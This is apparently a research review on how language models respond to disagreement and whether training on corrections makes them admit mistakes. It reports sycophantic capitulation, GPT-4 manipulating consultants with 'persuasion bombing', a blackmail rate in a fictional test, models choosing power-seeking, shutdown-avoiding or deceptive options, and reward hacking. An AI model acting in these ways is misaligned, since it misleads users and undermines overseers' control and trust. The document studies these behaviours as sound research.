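Comparing two finished models can't show whether corrections in the training data reduce the blind spot, even when one model is built from the other. On a task that involves tracking shuffled objects, Tsui measured a blind spot of 86% in Llama-3.3-70B and 2% in a version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. That reasoning is full of corrections, but it is also much longer than ordinary answers and works through problems in smaller steps. To isolate the effect of the corrections, researchers would have to remove them from the training examples, keep everything else the same and train the model again.

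## Tests and field studies in which someone disputes the model's answer

When somebody disagrees with a language model, it can be too stubborn or too easily swayed. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found both faults in the same models. They asked questions with two possible answers, such as whether the latitude of a town called Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. In a second turn, they told the model how another language model, with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%, had responded to the same question. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. The model could then keep its answer or change it.

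They also varied whether the model could see its first answer, replacing it with "xx" in half of the conditions. This makes the model forget its choice, which can't be done with a person, because the model has only the text in front of it. Averaged over every kind of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%.

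Some of the changes in the hidden condition are due to chance, since a model that answers from scratch may choose differently. But seeing its first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it. When the adviser gave no answer, and so no new information, Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right if its first answer was hidden and 21 points too high if it was visible.

This attachment disappeared when the researchers said the visible answer came from a different model. Gemma then changed it 33.2% of the time, about as often as when it saw no answer. Tsui and Chen and colleagues also found that models treat a statement differently when it seems to come from someone else. Gemma wasn't just copying what it saw, either. When the researchers replaced its right answer with a wrong one in an easy test about which of two numbers was even, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time.

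### How much a disagreement should count

Bayes' rule gives the right response to the adviser. If *p* is the model's confidence in its answer and *a* is the adviser's accuracy, the model's confidence after a disagreement should be

*p*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

A model that has 90% confidence in its answer and receives a contrary one from an adviser who is right 70% of the time should still have 79% confidence in its original answer. It should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched much too readily when its first answer was hidden.

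| Adviser's accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

On a question with two possible answers, advice that is right half the time carries no information, so the model should ignore it. Kumaran and colleagues found that, overall, disagreement moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, while agreement moved it 1.1 times as far. When Gemma could see its first answer, disagreement still counted double after they adjusted for the boost in confidence from seeing it.

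In an ordinary chat, the model's earlier answer is always in its context, so both biases operate at once. In the experiment they nearly cancelled out, leaving Gemma about 9 points too confident in its first answer after a disagreement. A model could therefore look fairly well balanced on average while having two large biases.

A shortage of public admissions of error might explain why a model sticks to an answer it recognizes as its own, but it doesn't obviously explain why the model overreacts when someone disagrees.

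### How often models give way

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that in 2023, asking only "are you sure?" made models change 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Those models are now obsolete, and the figure doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites SycEval's 2025 results, which put the overall sycophancy rate at 58.2%, with models changing a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases. SycEval counts changes in either direction, so the other 43.5% were corrections, and about three quarters of the changes it counts as sycophancy left the user with a better answer. But the 14.7% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model's first answer was wrong, so it understates how often models abandon a right answer when they start with one.

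*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports separate rates for right and wrong first answers. These are its figures for GPT-4o mini under two of the three objections tested.

| Objection | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 15.7% | 67.0% |
| A casual but confident rebuttal | 61.2% | 21.0% |

GPT-4o mini kept most of its wrong answers after "Are you sure?" but gave up most of its right answers after the confident rebuttal, so any single figure for how stubborn it is would be misleading. The confident rebuttal led it to correct more errors, but also made a concession weaker evidence that the original answer was wrong. The model was about twice as likely to concede when wrong as when right after "Are you sure?", but only 1.3 times as likely after the confident rebuttal.

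Even so, every model in the study abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, whatever the objection. So these models do distinguish between their right and wrong answers, though not nearly well enough.

It isn't clear that newer models do better. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tried to persuade models towards both right and wrong answers over several turns, and reported a "concerning trend" towards sycophancy in the newer ones. In 2026 *FIGS* tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were often sycophantic and that about a third of the failures were severe. Its measure covers how models respond to users' feelings as well as whether they capitulate.

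Telling the eight models to put accuracy first made all of them less sycophantic, but it also made seven significantly more likely to fail in the opposite way, by being cold towards the user. The instructions didn't change the models' training data, so the models must have learned more from it than to be sycophantic at their usual rate.

### Consultants who met with persuasion

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick, studied management consultants using a model. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, the model answered objections with "persuasion bombing". This is the reverse of the usual worry in multiple-choice tests, which is that models give way too easily.

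Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, written for the MIT Sloan School of Management, is the fullest public summary of a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

When consultants first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologized, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the recommendation. After further questions, it used a wider range of appeals, to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with them. Some of its apologies put the blame elsewhere. In one, GPT-4 apologized for "the confusion" and then told the consultant they had not provided any financial data.

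Walsh reports that the study had 72 consultants, while Stackpole (2026) reports 244 in the Harvard Business Review article *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*. The smaller figure may include only those who tried to check GPT-4's work, since that is how Walsh describes the 72.

On his website, Stephen Downes points out that the model was OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. The second objection is more serious, because a model that sticks to one of two brands isn't necessarily doubling down if both are defensible investments. Many of the consultants' challenges were also requests for clarification or justification, and asking a model to justify a recommendation naturally produces arguments for it. To measure doubling down, the researchers would need to know which recommendations were wrong and how often GPT-4 withdrew them.

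The study still shows something that multiple-choice tests miss, which is that a model can apologize as part of defending its answer. Counting apologies would have made GPT-4 look more willing to admit mistakes just as it was insisting on its answer. Axios mentions another familiar pattern, in which a chatbot tells the user "you're exactly right, I got that wrong" and then makes another error.

### When only one reason is withdrawn

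Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether models can recognize that an answer is still right after one reason for it is withdrawn. In their simplest task, the rule is to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority and also the highest score, 9 against 7 and 5, so the answer is B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The answer should still be B because B has the highest score.

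Ten open-weight models all chose correctly at first, but after the withdrawal they kept the right answer only 46.7% of the time. In a second version, someone else had the top score, so the answer should have changed, and the models were right 93.1% of the time. Park and colleagues ran the same comparison on three existing reasoning tests.

| Task | Right before the withdrawal | Right after, if the answer should stay | Right after, if it should change |
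|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| Tracking a story (bAbI) | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% |

Three of the four tasks show the same bias towards change, and bAbI shows a smaller bias against it. The 93.1% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that ruled out any candidate who lost priority would score 100% when the answer should change and 0% when it shouldn't. The models made this mistake in some of their written reasoning, treating the withdrawal of B's priority as if B had dropped out.

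Writing a brief reason first raised the 46.7% to 74.5%, with almost no loss in the cases where the answer should change. Park and colleagues told five of the models to review the remaining evidence, but this instruction helped less. Averaged over the four tasks, those models kept only 3.2 percentage points more of the answers that should have stayed.

The user in this experiment never says the answer is wrong, so a wish to agree with the user isn't the most natural explanation, though asking the same question twice may hint that something was wrong with the first answer. The models seem to have trouble working out what a correction implies. More examples of people admitting errors might not help, and could make this worse if the people in them always changed their conclusion. Useful examples would include people who drop a bad argument and explain why they still believe its conclusion.

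### Explaining a mistake

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Brianne Lee (2026) found no link between how well a model explains an error after a user has corrected it and how good its judgment is. Lee gave six models three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and asked them to match each answer to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal and hesitant, and weaker models usually attributed it to one of the adults. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the true ages and asked the model to explain its choices.

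DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical. Its explanations mentioned stereotypes or stereotyping in 68 of 114 sessions and began by thanking the user in 108. When the models saw the answers without any background, DeepSeek had also been the least accurate, at 23%, and the most confident, at 88%.

Comparing all six models is a little unfair, because an accurate model has fewer errors to explain. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% of the answers correctly in the same condition, so it often had no mistake to attribute to stereotyping. Comparing only the three weakest models is fairer.

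| Model | Accuracy without background | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 68 of 114 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 2 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 5 of 113 |

All three models were right about one time in three, as they would have been by guessing, yet one admitted to stereotyping in most sessions and the others almost never did. Eloquent self-criticism evidently depends on something other than how good a model's judgment is, most likely the style it learned in training.

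The study used only three texts, and Lee counted words instead of judging the explanations. Each session was also separate, so the models had no chance to apply what they had just said. Giving a model new texts after it had explained its errors would show whether the explanation helped.

### Where capitulation begins

If models learn to capitulate from web text, they should already capitulate before post-training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, using 13 checkpoints from five families of 7- or 8-billion-parameter models. Each family included a base model, which had been pretrained but not post-trained.

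In one test, the model answered a multiple-choice question and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," without giving an argument or another answer. Yao and colleagues looked only at questions the model had first answered correctly, and sorted them into fifths by how firmly it held its answer. The base models abandoned no more than 20% of their answers in almost every group, and close to none of the firmest. The finished assistants abandoned more than half of their loosely held answers, and between 6% and 52% of the firmest. In the Tülu 3 family, the models abandoned correct answers most often straight after supervised fine-tuning, and less often after preference training. In the OLMo 2 family, the rate rose at every stage of training.

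Assistants changed their answers even more often when the user named another answer. When "I think the answer is B" came before the question, they followed the suggestion on 12% to 52% of the questions they could otherwise answer. When it came as a reply to their answer, they switched on 61% to 100%. The OLMo 2 assistants gave up all of their firmest answers. Qwen2.5's assistant switched on only about a quarter of its firmest answers, so post-training doesn't have to make assistants give in as often as OLMo 2's did.

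*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang et al.) seems to contradict this, because its base models abandoned correct answers more often than the finished assistants did.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

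The two studies used different objections. Yang and colleagues followed SycEval, whose rebuttals start simply and escalate to justifications and citations. Such rebuttals could sway a base model if, as nostalgebraist argues, pretraining teaches it to treat statements as information. Yao and colleagues found this effect in a separate test. Claims placed before a question swayed every base model, and a professor's claims had more influence than those of a stranger who was usually wrong. So a base model may keep its answer when someone merely expresses doubt, but change it when the objection includes what looks like evidence.

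That probably explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. Yao and colleagues cite another study in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half their answers after a bare challenge. Base models also write a lot of incoherent text, and researchers who filter it differently will get different rates.

The SmolLM3 figures also leave out midtraining, which came between pretraining and fine-tuning and lowered the model's rate from 65.9% to 24.5%. Supervised fine-tuning then raised it to 53.4%, so in this family, at least, learning to imitate an assistant's answers undid most of the improvement.

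### Firmness without better judgment

A model can change its answers less often without being harder to influence. Yao and colleagues measure a model's lead, which is the log probability it gives its own answer minus the log probability it gives the suggested one. A suggestion reduces the lead by an amount they call the push. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

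In a made-up example, one model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the alternative 10%, so its lead is ln(80 ÷ 10), or about 2.1. A second model, at 98% and 1%, has a lead of about 4.6. A suggestion that reduces each lead by 3 changes the first model's answer but not the second's, even though it influences both equally.

Post-training multiplied the models' typical lead by between 2 and 20, but changed their accuracy on most of the tests by only a few points. Larger leads make models more resistant to valid corrections as well as to bad suggestions. Post-training could therefore cause models to double down even if people often admitted mistakes on the web, because a model that is too sure of its answers needs too much persuading to change them.

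### Do raters reward agreement?

Many researchers blame capitulation on preference training, and there is good evidence that people like agreement. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that found that people, and the models trained to predict their ratings, often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reviews research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and thought them less biased.

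Yang and colleagues also looked for this preference for agreement in the data used to train their three families of models. They first found a pattern in each model's internal activations that distinguishes agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, then measured how strongly each training example evoked it. In all three families, the answers raters chose evoked the pattern more strongly than the answers they rejected. By this measure, preference training does push models towards agreement.

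However, the push had little effect on behavior. Across three models and three benchmarks, preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. One reason may be that the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning as in preference training. The four datasets that most strongly evoked the agreement pattern were also all fine-tuning datasets.

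OLMo 3's rate of agreeing with users' opinions rose most during its last stage of training, which used no raters. That stage, reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, raised the rate by 11.7 points, compared with 2.2 points for preference training. Yang and colleagues don't explain this.

Raters could still be responsible indirectly. Developers often use stronger models to write the example answers for fine-tuning, and those models have already been through preference training. A new model could learn the raters' preferences by imitating these answers, before its own preference training begins. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, because the companies behind the stronger models don't publish how they trained them.

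Kumaran and colleagues also suspect training on human feedback, but they argue that ordinary sycophancy doesn't fit their results. A sycophantic model should overreact to agreement as well as to disagreement, but Gemma hardly overreacted to agreement.

### Holding firm from the web, apologizing from assistant data

A shortage of admissions alone can't explain why models give in, but a model could learn to double down and to give in at different stages of training. It might learn from web text to stand by its answers, because most writers never take anything back, and then learn from assistant data to apologize whenever a user objects.

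The base models that kept their answers when a user merely expressed doubt fit the first half of this account. So do Yang and colleagues' training data scores, in which pretraining text evoked the agreement pattern least in all three families. Neither finding supports it strongly. The pattern came from multiple-choice questions about opinions, and web pages might score low on it just because they don't look like conversations. A base model that has written "C" may also write "C" again just because models tend to repeat earlier text. Yao and colleagues tested bare objections only on right answers, so their results don't show that base models also keep wrong ones.

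The evidence for the second half is better, because models already gave in to a bare objection after supervised fine-tuning in both families that Yao and colleagues could follow stage by stage. An assistant can also learn the words of an apology separately from conceding. The OLMo-2 model in *Room to Reconsider* usually told users they were right but kept most of its correct answers, and GPT-4 apologized to the consultants without changing its recommendation. Such wording could well come from fine-tuning data, where Šekrst found some other stock phrases far more common than on the web.

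No one seems to have checked how assistants respond to objections in the fine-tuning data itself. The objections there may nearly always be justified, because people who write or select example conversations have little reason to include a user who is mistaken. Suppose 1,000 training conversations contain an objection and the user is right in 950 of them. An assistant that conceded every time would be right 95% of the time, and the model would have only 50 examples from which to learn when to stand by its answer. The data would then be short of examples of someone politely declining to admit an error they didn't make, rather than of admissions of error.

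The fine-tuning data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 is public, so researchers could search it for every conversation in which a user disputes an answer, check whether the answer was right, and record whether the assistant conceded.

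## Experiments that add corrections to pretraining text

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Ye, Xu and colleagues suggest that models don't correct themselves mid-answer because their training text contains few or no examples of anyone doing so, which is very close to the scarcity hypothesis. They didn't check how rare such corrections are, but they tested what happens when pretraining text contains a great many of them.

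### Arithmetic with false starts

Ye and colleagues used a computer program to write all of the training text, so they could control every mistake in it. Each math problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the numbers of backpacks in different film studios. The arithmetic is easy because the program keeps only remainders after division by 23, but it is hard to work out the quantities in an order that makes each one computable. The researchers trained models about the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on these problems and their solutions.

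Models most often fail on such problems by starting to compute a quantity before they have everything it depends on. Ye and colleagues inserted this kind of mistake. At the start of each step, with a fixed probability *p*, the program names a quantity that can't be computed yet, then adds a special token that cancels it. It then draws again, so a step can have several false starts. The average per step is *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), which is one false start for every four steps when *p* is 20% and one for every step when *p* is 50%.

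Here is an invented example. A red box holds 3 pens, a blue box holds 2 more than a red box, and a drawer holds as many as the two boxes together. With *go back* standing for the special token, the solution might read:

> Define red box as r; so r = 3. Define drawer as *go back*. Define blue box as b; so b = r + 2 = 5. Define drawer as d; so d = r + b = 8. Answer: 8.

The first attempt at the drawer comes too early, because the solution hasn't yet worked out the blue box.

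Ye and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, so the models whose data contained more false starts trained on fewer problems. They then tested the models on problems longer than any in the training data, and counted a solution as right only if every step was right. These are the results for the longest problems in two of the test sets, with the average over all the tests.

| Probability of a false start | 23 operations (trained on up to 15) | 32 operations (trained on up to 21) | Average, all tests |
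|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (error-free) | 77.7% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
| 5% | 83.9% | 86.9% | 93.3% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| 40% | 90.6% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| 50% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 97.5% |

Each score is the best of four results, from two training runs each tested with two ways of generating answers, so a difference of a point or two means little. But the overall trend is clear. On the 23-operation problems, the model trained with the most false starts failed less than a third as often as the one trained on perfect solutions.

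Models trained on text with a 20% error rate still made fewer than 0.3 false starts per problem, even on long problems. A model usually writes the most probable next step, which can be a right one even when half of the training steps begin with an error. In an example from Ye and colleagues, two right steps and eight wrong ones are available. If the text starts wrongly half the time, each right step has a probability of 25% and each wrong one only about 6%.

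For the same reason, Ye and colleagues didn't need to mask the wrong tokens, a technique that lets the model read a mistake without learning to predict it. At a 50% rate, average accuracy was 97.7% with masking and 97.5% without. Masking did reduce false starts at this rate; without it, the model made two to four per problem.

The experiment shows that corrections in pretraining text can cause a model to correct itself. But it changes both the number of visible errors and the share that are corrected. The error-free text had no errors to correct, and the other texts included a correction for every error. Ye and colleagues didn't train a model on uncorrected errors, which would most closely match a web page whose author never retracts anything.

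### Noticing an error and recovering from it

The models trained only on perfect solutions could already detect many of their errors. Ye and colleagues used a probe to read whether the quantity a model had just named was ready to compute. The probe was 99% accurate over all quantities, but it recognized only about 60% of the model's mistakes.

Next, whenever the probe signaled an error, the model went back to the end of the previous sentence and tried again, up to ten times per solution. This raised accuracy on the 23-operation problems only from 78% to 80%. A perfect error detector would have raised it much more, so even a small rate of false signals removed much of the benefit. Models trained on false starts were far more accurate than the probe-assisted model, without any detector.

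This complicates the idea that models know how to correct themselves and just need a prompt to begin. Tsui found that adding "Wait" greatly helped ordinary chat models, but those models had learned from web text and conversations. Ye and colleagues' models, trained on error-free data, had never seen a correction and gained little from a chance to start again.

### Whether the lesson can wait

Ye and colleagues also took models trained only on perfect solutions and fine-tuned them on text with a 20% rate of false starts. They mostly used LoRA, a low-compute method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions to them.

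| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error-free pretraining only | 91.8% |
| The same, then LoRA on false starts | 85.2% to 92.9% |
| The same, then full training on false starts | 96.9% |
| Pretraining on false starts | 96.2% |

The smallest LoRA adapters made the models worse, and the best improved them by about a point. Training all the weights worked, but it used as many tokens as the original pretraining. Ye and colleagues conclude that corrections should be included in pretraining, and "strongly discourage" teaching error correction by fine-tuning.

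Their evidence doesn't fully support that advice. Their LoRA fine-tuning changed only some of the model's weights, and their error-free arithmetic models had seen no corrections beforehand. Models pretrained on the web have seen some. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* tested 40 partly trained copies of OLMo-2 on six kinds of task, adding "Wait," after a wrong attempt. In 154 of the 240 combinations of copy and task, the model explicitly corrected at least one of its own errors, and in 231 it corrected at least one planted error. One success per combination is a low threshold, but fine-tuning might work much better on an ordinary model, which already has some of this ability, than on theirs.

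### Taking back steps that were right

Real mathematical text doesn't come with labeled mistakes, so Ye and colleagues tried an easier way to make them. They copied the name of a quantity from later in a correct solution, inserted it earlier, and then retracted it. Some of these insertions weren't mistakes, because the quantity could already have been computed at that point, so the text contained unwarranted retractions as well as warranted ones.

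Unwarranted retractions did no harm at a 10% rate, where average accuracy was 95.5%, slightly above the 94.9% with genuine mistakes. At 50%, accuracy fell to 74.6%, far below the 91.8% with error-free text. The models also went back more often than those trained on genuine mistakes, probably because the text contained so many unwarranted retractions that they could no longer learn when going back was appropriate.

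This is probably the paper's most useful result for the scarcity hypothesis. More corrections improved the models as long as the corrections mostly followed real errors. Upsampling every apology in a web corpus, deserved or not, might cause the same decline. Unwarranted retractions also do less harm in arithmetic, where a model that cancels a good step can take it later, than in a chatbot, where withdrawing a right answer leaves the user worse off.

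### Two models play Countdown

Gandhi and colleagues changed the training text of a real pretrained model to study why similar models gain different amounts from reinforcement learning. They first trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models played poorly at first, but after 250 steps of identical training, Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%.

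Qwen had checked its results and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama from the start. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time, so Gandhi and colleagues suspected that Llama did this too rarely for the training to build on. They tested this by fine-tuning Llama on 1,000 worked games before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote several versions of these examples, all with backtracking and some also with verification or other habits.

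With this preparation, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with an empty chain of reasoning, or with one of equal length made of placeholder tokens, left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so extra room to write wasn't enough. Backtracking alone produced a large improvement, but every set of real examples included it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the other habits would have worked without it.

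Gandhi and colleagues also trained Llama on examples that showed the same habits of checking and changing course but all ended in wrong answers. After reinforcement learning, this version did as well as the one trained on right answers, so the habits evidently mattered more than the quality of the solutions. But the reinforcement learning rewarded right answers, which gave the model plenty of chances to unlearn the errors. The result doesn't show that wrong answers in pretraining text would be harmless without such a stage afterward.

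### Rewriting mathematical web pages

A model trained on examples from Countdown games might learn only Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues repeated the test with more general text. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to sort OpenWebMath documents by whether they showed the four habits counted in the Countdown test, and then to rewrite the documents as a question, a first-person train of thought and an answer. This gave two sets of 8.3 million tokens, one rich in backtracking, verification and the other two habits, and one with almost none of them.

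Llama received further pretraining on one set or the other, followed by the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. With the enriched set, it performed about as well as Qwen and kept using the habits throughout. With the depleted set, it improved little and behaved much like the original Llama.

This experiment bears more directly on the causal claim than the arithmetic one does, because it used text that began as web pages and an ordinary model. It also had a control set with the same amount of text in the same format. But the two sets came from different documents, and only the rewriting instructions for the enriched set explicitly asked for the target habits. Some of the enriched set's backtracking may therefore have come from Qwen rather than the original web pages. The enriched set also combined all four habits, so the improvement can't be credited to backtracking alone.

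The small size of the sets counts against the strongest form of the scarcity hypothesis. Llama's original pretraining had apparently left it short of these habits, as the hypothesis predicts, but 8.3 million tokens, a tiny amount by pretraining standards, were enough to make up the difference in this game. If so little text can repair a shortage, developers who add reasoning examples in midtraining may already have repaired it, even if corrections are still rare on the web.

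### Documents about how an AI behaves

Other researchers add documents to pretraining to change a model's character instead of its reasoning. Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the largest controlled test of this kind in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion in midtraining. In one version, about 1% of the text was synthetic articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well.

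The researchers then gave the models thousands of two-way choices, each with an option that would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or deceive people. The ordinary model chose this option 45% of the time, and the model trained on the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions that no document had been written to match, the rates were 40% and 6%. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates on the first set of questions were 34% and 9%.

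So the content of pretraining text can still affect a model's choices after post-training, as the scarcity hypothesis requires, but the direction of the effect may not be predictable. A third model, trained on extra documents about AIs behaving badly, chose the bad option 51% of the time before post-training. That was more often than the ordinary model, but after post-training it chose the bad option less often than the ordinary model did. Adding documents about AIs behaving well only in the last 1% of base training worked almost as well as adding them throughout, with final rates of choosing the bad option of 15.2% and 13.2% respectively.

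The documents in this experiment are about AIs rather than people, which suggests a version of the scarcity hypothesis in which the important shortage is of text about AIs admitting mistakes. What people write about chatbots could matter too. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes earlier research in which documents stating that language models exploit flaws in their rewards made models do so more, and documents stating the opposite made them do so less. Web pages complaining that chatbots never admit errors might likewise contribute to models' reluctance to admit them.

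In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained Claude models on synthetic documents about the company's constitution, its published account of how Claude should behave. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to "take ownership of its behavior and mistakes" without excessive anxiety or self-flagellation. The researchers also added about 12,000 stories showing good "mental health", including some with characters who handle self-criticism.

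Training a model on a large set of such documents and stories reduced its rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%, and the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues don't report testing whether the models became more willing to admit errors. Neither do Tice and colleagues, although some of their questions concern sycophancy. The passage on mistakes is a small part of a long constitution, so even if later Claude models admit more mistakes, it would be hard to separate the passage's effect from that of everything else in their training.

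### Describing a virtue and showing it

A model can learn that it should admit its mistakes without learning to admit them. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about fictional dispatchers who choose crews for trading ships. One set describes dispatchers who follow a seven-rule charter even when a cheaper crew is available. The models then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price favored the same crew.

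When the two later conflicted, a model with the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored profit reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the model still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Similarly, a chatbot could praise intellectual humility and still defend a date it got wrong.

Baines and colleagues also left two of the seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples, to test whether the documents alone would teach those rules. In GLM-4.5-Air, the larger of the two models in this comparison, the documents raised compliance with the two rules from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when the documents described the rules but never showed anyone following them. If the same is true of concessions, a web page where someone admits an error should do more to make a model willing to concede mistakes than an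 essay on the importance of admitting errors.

Results from invented trading rules may not carry over to honesty, which a model has already read a great deal about. But they show that a small amount of assistant data can override a much larger body of documents, in this case 164 examples against 190 million tokens. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports another failure. Researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 200 million tokens of documents presenting reward hacking, or gaming a test to score well, as compatible with good behavior. They hoped this would keep a model that learned to reward hack from misbehaving more broadly, but it didn't.

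### From a false start to "I was wrong"

The experiments that improved self-correction all measured it in mathematics, and the experiments about character didn't measure self-correction. We therefore don't know whether the training that improved self-correction would also make a model more honest with people, and there are reasons to doubt that it would.

Ye and colleagues' models never take back a false statement. In the pen example, the solution names the drawer, then abandons it before giving a number. This is more like o1 stopping to compute a degree than a chatbot admitting that Hillary Clinton wasn't born in New York. The problem also contains everything the model needs to discover its error, whereas a model that has misremembered a birthplace has to find the contradicting fact in its own weights, and may represent the wrong answer as true.

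The arithmetic text and the Countdown games also include nobody who has relied on the wrong answer, objected to it or might think less of the writer. If people seldom admit mistakes in public partly because of how others might see them, text in which writers correct themselves privately won't supply the missing public admissions.

Training a model to reach correct answers can stop it from saying when it has made a mistake. Early in its training on Countdown, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried combinations until it found the right one, without commenting on those that failed. This was still a kind of self-correction, and it is efficient in a game. In a conversation, it would mean replacing a wrong answer without mentioning that it was wrong.

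Some transfer is still plausible, because a model trained on many texts that change course after an error may be more likely to begin a sentence with "Actually, that's wrong" in any subject. Researchers could check this with little effort by asking Gandhi and colleagues' two versions of Llama the questions about politicians' birthplaces that Yang and Jia used, and comparing how many right and wrong answers each version retracts.

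### The missing experiment on web text

None of these studies varied how often people admit mistakes in otherwise natural web text. To do so, researchers would need a large set of passages in which a writer makes an error and later admits it, and several versions of the same corpus with different numbers of these passages.

| Version of the corpus | The writer's error | The writer's admission |
|---|---|---|
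| Natural | Kept | Kept |
| Silent | Kept | Removed |
| Polished | Replaced with the right claim | Removed |
| Enriched | Repeated more often | Repeated more often |

The silent version leaves errors uncorrected, while the polished version fixes them without mentioning them. Comparing the two would separate the changes that Ye and colleagues made together. If the model trained on silent text doubled down more than the one trained on polished text, the harm would come from seeing errors stand. If the two behaved alike, and both admitted fewer errors than a model trained on natural text, the missing admissions would be the likelier cause.

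As a control for the enriched version, researchers could repeat an equal amount of similar forum and blog text without admissions, because passages with admissions probably come from more conversational parts of the web. They should also keep the admissions in people's own words, since a language model that rewrites them may introduce its own patterns, as Qwen may have done with the mathematical pages.

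Researchers would need to test the models before and after post-training. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, so four versions and a control would take about 100,000, which is substantial but not prohibitive. Adding the text only at the end of pretraining would take far less computing, but it would test the effect of concentrated late exposure, while the scarcity hypothesis is about admissions scattered thinly throughout the pretraining text.

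## Experiments that teach correction through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, so experiments on it are easier to run. Their results seem to conflict, though. Tsui greatly reduced the blind spot in one model with about 5,000 examples, while Wu and colleagues trained smaller models on many more corrections and saw little improvement. The two studies tested different kinds of error, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

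### Five thousand borrowed corrections

Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from Mixture-of-Thoughts, the collection of reasoning traces with a median of 30 correction markers. The table shows how often the model corrected planted errors before and after this training.

| Dataset | In its own answer | In a user's message | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 (trivial questions) | 13.6% → 61.9% | 79.7% → 67.8% | 82.9% → 8.8% |
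| GSM8K-SC (school problems) | 1.9% → 36.3% | 65.2% → 55.6% | 97.1% → 34.7% |
| PRM800K-SC (harder problems) | 2.0% → 23.2% | 18.1% → 29.5% | 88.9% → 21.2% |

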